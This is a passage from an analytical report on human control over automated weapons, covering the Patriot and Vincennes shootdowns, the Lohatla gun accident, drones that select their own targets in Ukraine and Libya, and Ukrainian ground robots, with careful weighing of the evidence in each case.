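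The software classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered the IFF signal. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those known to be in Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

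The crew therefore knew almost nothing that the software did not, and their approval added little to its classification. Their training also made them less likely to refuse. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

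Less than two weeks later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered one of them to launch status. Batteries with similar radars and software can make the same mistake, though two reports may have looked like confirmation. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) had asked whether chronic problems with the upgraded Patriot contributed. The official summary, published in December 2004, did not say why the batteries misidentified the jet.

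The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

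Even an accurate system can mislead its crew under these conditions. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 13 alarms, of which four, nearly a third, would be false. A crew who knew that the software was right about 99.99% of friendly flights might trust every alarm.

The board found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and to create safe return corridors for aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit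 warning for every kind of IFF failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the British recommendations.

The people who fired on the Tornado already controlled the launch. These remedies, a working IFF system or a link to headquarters, would have given them a reason not to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and weapons, but people identified the target, judged its intentions and decided to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes their actions almost second by second. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data recordings.

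The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim another that equipment fell over in the control room. An operator checking the new aircraft's IFF saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had not sent the code, which probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the IFF receiver kept picking up signals from the area round the airport until someone changed its coverage by hand.

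The code appeared only briefly, but several people heard the report of an F-14, and someone put that label on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. From then on, the crew's beliefs no longer matched the ship's data.

| | Recorded data | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code of a type that civilian aircraft use | An F-14, on the basis of the military code |
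| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, and at 7,800 feet according to the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots in the same report |
| Course | Inside its air corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre | Leaving its route to attack |

The sailor who repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, that the sailor had misread the console or that others had mistaken ranges for altitudes. The 7,800-foot figure matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

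Nobody corrected the mistake. The large display could not show altitude, and Rogers was occupied with the gunboats. The officer advising him on air threats could have checked the console in front of him but did not. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The crew trusted their colleagues over an accurate machine, which is almost the reverse of automation bias.

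Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing of the threat, and he held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile point at which he had planned to engage. Another officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The ship also broadcast warnings, but some went out on a military frequency, and the airline pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one. The regional commander agreed to the attack on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but had no live data with which to check the identification and so could not have caught the error.

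The case is strong evidence against the belief that a human authoriser prevents mistakes. Rogers, a trained captain, had the legal authority and several minutes to refuse, and a second commander had approved firing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

This does not show that the ship should have decided by itself, because a machine with orders to shoot at any "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings might have killed the same people. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the contact would still have had that classification without the F-14 label. Crowe also doubted that the false altitude reports were pivotal, whereas General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have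 been.

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large display, a way to make the IFF receiver follow the selected aircraft, and exercises that included simulated airliners. Crowe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These changes would have made the crew's error easier to notice while leaving the decision to them.

### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a South African exercise at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The first press accounts described a robot out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a "computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) gave a software glitch as one early theory and noted that this type of gun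 can target aircraft and fire automatically.

The official account is quite different. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual, aimed them at targets on the ground and clamped the barrels in position (Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left towards the other guns, which stood 20 metres apart, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, too fast for any supervisor to stop it if that timing is right.

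A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the connection between the hand-drive selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

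*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, were missing. The broken connection could explain why the gun turned, and the crew were already firing, so the accident can be explained without a software fault. But the published findings do not establish why no other safeguard stopped the barrel.

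The government did not publish the full report. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) records an opposition party's complaint that parliament could not check the board's reasoning. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete but called the matter sensitive, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

Lohatla is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons, even though the gun could operate autonomously. It does show that authorising a shot doesn't guarantee control over where it goes. A ground robot's turret could also fail after its operator had correctly approved a target, and a physical stop would then protect nearby soldiers better than a second approval.

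### Comparing the cases

| Case | Human role | Time to decide | Information | Official finding on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | In the loop, since the crew launched the missile | About one minute | Wrong classification and no IFF reply | No negligence |
| F/A-18 | In or on the loop, depending on how the final launch command was given | Short | Two mistaken reports of a missile | Breaches of procedure |
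| Iran Air 655 | In the loop | Under four minutes | Correct data, but wrong spoken reports | No culpable conduct by the crew |
| Lohatla | In the loop, on manual | Under a second once the gun swung | Probably no useful warning | Mechanical failure, no negligence |

Classifying a weapon by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop explains little about these outcomes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no evidence contradicting their screen, while the crew of the Vincennes had such evidence and did not use it. Humans approved both attacks, so requiring human approval would not have changed either outcome.

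Three of the four cases involve air defence, where supervisors have unusually little time and may believe they are about to die. The operator of a remote gun robot on a road usually has more time and is in less danger, but could still feel strong pressure to shoot first if other soldiers depend on the robot for protection.

These accidents also cannot show how often supervision works, because nobody counted the errors that operators caught. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. If their software misclassified only those two, the crews caught none of its errors, but if it misclassified 100, they caught 98.

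### Who took the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the blame for an accident falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or managed it.

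One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Blaming only the operators leaves out the designers and managers who made their mistakes likely.

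Early coverage of the Vincennes followed this pattern. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. The sailors had misread good data, so the case is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, but the IFF receiver and the large display had made their errors easier to make and harder to catch.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel, and Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Pentagon faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without verifying it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn, according to another copy of the US Department of Defense report.

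The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also escaped blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the jet's IFF. The British inquiry found a much wider range of causes, in the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, training, communications and the planning of air routes. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings in the F/A-18 case. White's father, an air force veteran, told Ricks that he did not hold the operators responsible.

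Elish's concept therefore fits the press coverage of the Vincennes better than it fits the official decisions. In these military cases, the greater problem was often that nobody answered for the deaths, even when a person had authorised the shot. Clearing an operator who had bad information may be fair, but it does not settle who should answer for the software, the training or the missing radio link.

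## Drones that choose their targets in war

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose their video feed seconds before impact, whereas the crews that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner had a radar picture until they fired. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. Armies put jammers next to whatever they want to protect, so interference is worst near the target. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. Without software to help steer it, a drone that loses its link misses or crashes.

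With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and marks it on the screen. Software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the pilot. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, May 2026) describes the software-guided phase as the final several hundred metres, but the distance can be longer. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that drones could recognise targets from 1 km away on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in the best conditions.

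### How common terminal guidance is and how often it hits

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. In March, Breaking Defense (2025) put the AI-guided share of the drones Ukraine bought at 0.5%, or about 10,000, though the true number may have been much higher. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share, but according to Trench Art, small quadcopters got terminal guidance on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

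By August 2026, Ukrainian units were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The ministry wanted the technology on every front-line drone. In September, RBC-Ukraine reported that hits with AI terminal guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, citing Brave1, the government body that promotes defence technology. Without the number of hits in January, the increase doesn't show what share of all strikes use the software.

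Estimates of how much autonomous navigation improves drones' accuracy are large but rough. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that jamming had cut the hit rate of manually flown drones to between 30% and 50% (GZERO Media, *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, 2024). CSIS puts the rate at 10–20% and says that autonomous navigation raises it to 70–80%. Analysts often describe the gain as "three to four times", which cannot be right for a drone that already hits 40% of the time, since tripling that rate would exceed 100%. These figures come from officials and analysts, not controlled comparisons, and the benefit must depend on how heavily the enemy is jamming.

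The September trial described earlier was more systematic, although there was no enemy fire. Each company had up to three attempts to hit a moving vehicle and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed. Such a test measures whether the drone reaches the object it has locked on to, but not whether that object was a lawful target.

### Following a target and finding one

A drone with terminal guidance can have a human in the loop even if nobody can stop it during its final approach, because a person chose the specific vehicle and authorised the attack on it. The ICRC does not count such a weapon as autonomous. The drone strikes only a short time after the pilot's decision. At 20 metres a second, it covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds and the last 2 km in 100 seconds, but the vehicle's crew could climb out and surrender in that time, especially at the longer distance.

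When a drone searches an area for targets, its software chooses which object to attack. If the link to its operator is down, the human is out of the loop, because nobody can authorise or stop the attack.

A drone that follows a target chosen by an operator needs little technical change to choose its own. According to a November 2026 study by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a research group, a computer the size of a credit card can keep a drone on course to an object that an operator has chosen. A somewhat more expensive module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify possible targets. In theory a person then confirms the choice, but the drone needs no new hardware to attack without confirmation.

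The study also explains why Russia would want to take that step. For a person to choose a moving target far behind the front, an army needs satellite communications or a chain of radio relays. Without them, it can attack only fixed objects at known coordinates, unless the drone can search by itself. The study adds that the drones are so cheap and numerous that even a 25% error rate would not matter militarily. Some of those errors would be attacks on the wrong thing, a serious danger to people near the target.

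Some current systems are close to the boundary. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the pilot may not see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. If the pilot orders an attack on the square, a human has authorised it, but the software found the target and the human may have had no way to check it. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have described another such system, the Bumblebee, made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. LB.ua reports that it can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot.

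Ukraine's interceptors, which target Russian Shahed attack drones rather than people, also vary in whether a human must approve each interception. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described one that automates 95% of an interception, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. An operator still selects the Shahed and gives the order, so the human is in the loop. The Cipher Brief reports that another model, the Octopus, does not need approval for each interception. It is therefore an on-the-loop weapon if somebody is supervising it.

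### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case of an autonomous attack on people rests on two paragraphs of a 548-page report. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel said they used remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

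The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while out of contact. A Kargu-2 that did not need a link to its operator may still have had one, and the report's use of "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. An article in The Verge applied the report's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but in the report it refers to Pantsir air-defence systems.

Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints part of the article, which quotes two specialists who read the evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used AI to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but said nobody knew whether it had been. Howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, so it was hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

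The panel's methods were better suited to finding breaches of the embargo, its main task, than to establishing how a drone was controlled. According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, the panel's members worked largely at a distance, from testimony and social media, because of the fighting and the pandemic. Photographs can show that a Turkish drone reached Libya, but someone would have had to monitor its radio signals to show that it flew without a link. Even the date is uncertain, since the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

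The drone's maker, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator must press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone strikes, as The EurAsian Times (2021) reports. He said the drone used autonomous technology only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. But STM had advertised the drone's machine learning as a way to respond to targets, including people. The company had a commercial reason to advertise this capability, and a legal and political reason to deny the claim.

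A human was in the loop in these attacks if Guleryuz was right, but out of the loop if the drones searched for targets without a link to an operator. The public evidence does not show which account is correct, so Libya is a documented case only of a weapon with possible autonomous functions reaching a war.

### Near Bakhmut, 2024

The Ukrainian test is easier to classify, but the only evidence for it is one man's account. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He had spoken at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions in "Terminator mode". "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of a drone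 in this mode. The ten drones had no video feed or other connection to an operator.

Operators then flew piloted drones over the area to see what had happened. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy said they found that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence so far that such a weapon has killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist his company had not repeated it.

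He had reason to know what happened, and the admission could embarrass a government that says it keeps humans in the loop. But he also sells autonomous technology, and is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. Even if the inspection happened as he described, it could show only who had been hit, not what the software had recognised. Nor could it show whether the software would have attacked a medic or a soldier with raised hands, though his description suggests that it would have.

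If the account is true, this was an attack with the human out of the loop. People chose the area and the time of launch. They had presumably checked that only Russian soldiers were there, which would be a real judgment about the attack, though not about either of the soldiers who died.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia is much better documented. A small fixed-wing drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The main investigation, Andrew Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (The New York Times, 2026), drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to choose its exact target itself, most likely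 propane tanks.

The evidence has several parts, and they do not all prove the same thing:

- **No antenna and no radio signals.** The drones could not communicate with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent, so it is not evidence that software chose the target.
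- **An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer.** The module is powerful enough to recognise objects. But it also held images of the terrain, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course, so it could have been there only for navigation.
- **The code.** Nobody had encrypted the module. Ukrainian officials said that the code on it showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

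The code is the only direct evidence of who selected the target, and outsiders have only the Ukrainian officials' description of it. Kramer's colleagues photographed Nvidia modules inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The independent evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that Russia was flying such drones at the city than for the claim about the drone that killed the civilians.

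Other evidence is consistent with this. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. In October, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that the military was detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in the sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Ukraine gains from publicising such attacks, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Still, the case is far stronger than the other two because there is physical evidence, a readable module and a repeated pattern.

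Nobody could authorise or stop the final attack, so the human was out of the loop. But the three people died because the drone crashed on the way, not because its software had selected them. People had already made the most questionable decision, to attack a petrol station in a city, and a human operator with a perfect video link could have carried out the same order. Local air defence officials told Kramer that in these trials Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

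### Why a human launch does not settle who selected the target

People launched every drone in these cases, so officials can always say that a human decided to attack, but those decisions were very different from case to case.

| Case | What people chose | What the software chose | Position of the human | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terminal guidance | A particular vehicle or person | The path to it | In the loop | Outsiders rarely see the pilot's screen |
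| Libya | Unknown | Possibly the target | Unknown | Nobody showed that the drones flew without a link |
| Near Bakhmut | An area and a time | The soldiers and the truck | Out of the loop, if the account is true | One witness, with a commercial interest |
| Zaporizhzhia | A petrol station and probably a type of object | Probably which tank to hit | Out of the loop | Only Ukrainian officials have described the code |

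The difference between the last two rows matters for the rules. The American directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, and the Geneva drafts contain a similar exception. A Russian lawyer could argue that the tanks at one identified petrol station are such a group, so people selected the target and the software only refined the aim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues instead that the operators had chosen only a category. Both descriptions are partly right, because the operators apparently specified a category and a place. The Bakhmut test would be much harder to defend in this way, because "whatever is in that area" specifies a place but no particular targets, and anyone who entered the area would have become a target.

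### How Ukraine justifies and limits such weapons

Ukraine's official position is that a person makes the final decision. According to RBC-Ukraine, the defence ministry repeated in August 2026 that it keeps a human in the loop and uses AI only to help find and assess targets. UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules are narrow or internal, but then outsiders can't tell what they cover.

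Fedorov, who had by then lost his post, told The New York Times in July that Ukraine's armed forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths were reported from those attacks. Testing such weapons on the enemy is difficult to reconcile with a ban on using them, since a test in Crimea is an attack.

The main justification for drones that choose their own targets is that they would protect drone pilots. Russia's drone unit Rubicon hunts Ukrainian pilots, and The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He wanted pilots to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country first, with full autonomy as the ultimate goal. Remote piloting would protect pilots without letting software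 choose whom to kill, provided that the link lasts until the pilot has picked a target. Pilot safety is therefore an argument for letting software select targets only when the whole route is jammed.

Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told LB.ua that it was no longer possible to stop the development of these drones. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that the trend was "a risk for the whole world".

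Some experts also defend these drones on humanitarian grounds. They told Kramer that weapons should in future be required to have AI, because a drone that can identify its target before it strikes is safer than a shell that hits whatever is there. Whether it is safer depends on what the drone replaces. Software that recognises tanks may well be an improvement on an unguided rocket fired at a town, but it is less likely to improve on a pilot who can see the street and call off the attack.

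Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so that "the battlefield has become a testing ground". The Zaporizhzhia drone, which could not get round a building, illustrates the problem. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a contributor's post on the ICRC's blog, argues on moral grounds that no autonomous system should select and attack a person without meaningful human control, and that such force will do most harm to those least able to resist it. This objection would presumably apply to the Bakhmut test even if everyone in the area was a lawful target.

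Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, criticises the official position for a different reason. He told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster machine. Hoskins also accepts that a country fighting for its existence will use whatever it has. The experiments on automation bias give some support to his point about deference, but they don't show that human approval is worthless, since a pilot who marks a vehicle before the software takes over has at least looked at it.

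Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that commanders may come to treat removing the human as a practical necessity long before anyone approves it. He adds that a software update can spread the change across whole units.

### What outsiders cannot check

Someone watching from the ground cannot tell whether a pilot is flying a drone. As Kallenborn said of the Libyan case, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage helps only sometimes. If a drone has no antenna or cable, nobody can have been steering it, but many drones have both a radio link and software that can work without one. The remains of these drones may show that they could fly either way, but not whether someone was steering them on their last flight. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize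 Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* adds that even the inside of a weapon may not reveal its capabilities clearly.

The best evidence would be a record of what the pilot saw, when the link failed, what the software locked on to and whether a person had marked it first. An army could store this record on its own computers while the link works, but once the link fails, the only copy may be on the drone and be destroyed when it explodes. Mako notes that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Zaporizhzhia was unusual because some of the drones failed to detonate and the module was not encrypted. Russia could make the most useful evidence in future wreckage unreadable by encrypting it.

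When Ukraine says that a person approved a strike, or STM says that an operator could have cancelled one, outsiders cannot confirm this any more than they can confirm Kokhanovskyy's story. An army that wanted to be believed could keep the pilot's recording up to the moment the link failed and show it to independent investigators. If the drone had been launched to search by itself, though, the recording would not show a target.

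## Ground robots that carry supplies and guns

A person still drives most ground robots in Ukraine, so there is seldom any doubt about whether software chose the target, as there is with some drones. But ground robots are harder to classify as armed or support robots, because armies use the same vehicles to carry water, lay mines and fire machine guns.

### Bomb disposal and load-carrying

The first widely used military ground robots kept soldiers away from bombs. In 1972 the British Army began using Wheelbarrow, a small remotely driven vehicle, against car bombs in Northern Ireland. It could fire a jet of water into a bomb to break it apart.

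In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Their maker, Foster-Miller, had put a machine gun on the Talon, a tracked robot that American troops already used for bomb disposal. A soldier controlled each robot and its gun remotely, but the robots apparently never shot at an enemy. In 2008 an army official, Kevin Fahey, said that a gun had moved when it was not meant to. Foster-Miller replied that this had happened only in testing, before the robots went to Iraq.

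Load-carrying robots developed separately. Boston Dynamics used Pentagon money to build a four-legged robot called BigDog in the mid-2000s and then the larger LS3, which could carry about 180 kg for soldiers on foot. The US Marines tested the LS3 in 2014 but soon shelved it, largely because its engine was loud enough to give away their position. The US Army preferred wheeled vehicles, and in 2019 it chose General Dynamics to build the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, which carries about 450 kg of a squad's gear. The company has also shown armed versions of the same family of vehicles.

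### What Ukraine's ground robots do

According to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026), Ukrainian forces began experimenting with ground robots for supply and evacuation in late 2023, when drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive near the front. By March 2025, brigades were also using them to lay mines and support infantry with gunfire, according to Meduza's *Bots on the ground* (2025).

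Ukraine publishes figures for orders and missions, but not for the number of robots in service. The defence ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by the summer of 2026, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). President Zelensky's target for the year was more than 50,000, which LB.ua (2026) called doubtful in May.

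Monthly missions by Ukraine's ground robots grew more than tenfold in under a year, from 2,931 in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine's robot army is now running 7,000 missions a month*, 2026) to 31,398 in October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Some of this growth may come from better record-keeping, because units earn "e-points", which they can spend on equipment, for each mission they document. But the number of units using ground robots also rose, from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March*, 2026), so much of the growth is probably real.

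The share of missions that involve weapons is harder to establish. The Insider's *Robots in arms* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer, Major Volodymyr Rovensky, as saying that 47% of missions were for supply and evacuation and about 25% for engineering, which includes laying and clearing mines. That leaves roughly 28% for combat and special tasks. The Kyiv Independent, however, describes the "vast majority" of missions as simple supply runs.

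Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has described its mission totals in different ways, so they cannot reliably show how much ground robots are used for supply rather than combat. *Over 7,000 missions in January* counted "combat and logistics missions" together, while *Robots at work* (2026) listed 7,511 missions for the same month as logistics and evacuation only. If the later totals leave out combat missions, they make supply look more dominant than it is.

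Other percentages measure how much of a job robots do, not how robots divide their time. Fakty's *НРК закрывают до 80% потребностей пехоты Третьего корпуса на передовой* (2026) reports such figures for the Third Army Corps. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) gives a far lower figure for evacuation.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
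| 47% | Robot missions that are for supply or evacuation | The Insider |
| About 25% | Robot missions that are for engineering, including mines | The Insider |
| Up to 80% | One corps' front-line infantry needs that robots meet | Fakty |
| Up to 90% | One corps' front-line evacuation tasks that robots carry out | Fakty |
| Up to 0.3% | All medical evacuations that robots carry out | UA.News |

The last two figures could both be true if robots bring casualties out of the most dangerous few kilometres in one corps' sector, while vehicles with drivers handle nearly all other medical journeys in the country. None of these reports gives a separate national figure for evacuation as a share of robot missions.

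Some combat robots carry guns, and others carry explosives that the operator detonates at the target. According to The Insider, one explosive robot destroyed the entrance to a Russian shelter during an attack in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. As a second approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender. In April 2026, in the village of Ternuvate, Russian soldiers came out of a building with their hands raised and lay down in front of a robot that had been firing a machine gun at them. Both surrenders succeeded because whoever controlled the robots recognised them and stopped attacking.

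Larger attacks may have begun. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) reports that, according to Russian channels, 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyman in late October 2026. Twenty reportedly carried grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. The Russians said they had repelled the attack with drones, and Ukraine had not confirmed it by 6 November.

### How long the robots last

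Ground robots are slow and often cross open land, so drones destroy many of them. The Insider reports that the average supply robot near Pokrovsk survived two trips. Robots on active parts of the front usually last three or four missions, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026).

Some robots must last longer than this, because if each had survived only four missions, October's missions would have used up nearly 8,000 robots. In the first eight months of 2026, the ministry recorded about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions, or roughly five for every robot it ordered in that period. This suggests that Ukraine needs thousands of new robots to keep up the pace, although five missions is not an average lifespan, because some of the ordered robots had not arrived and older ones did part of the work.

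Counts of destroyed robots are less reliable. The Insider reports that researchers had confirmed the loss of 207 Ukrainian and 71 Russian ground robots from photographs and videos by 1 April 2026. Such counts miss losses that nobody photographed or filmed. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but its General Staff's tally for the whole war was 3,213 on 23 November, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The figures may differ because some robots that were hit could be repaired, or because the two offices count differently.

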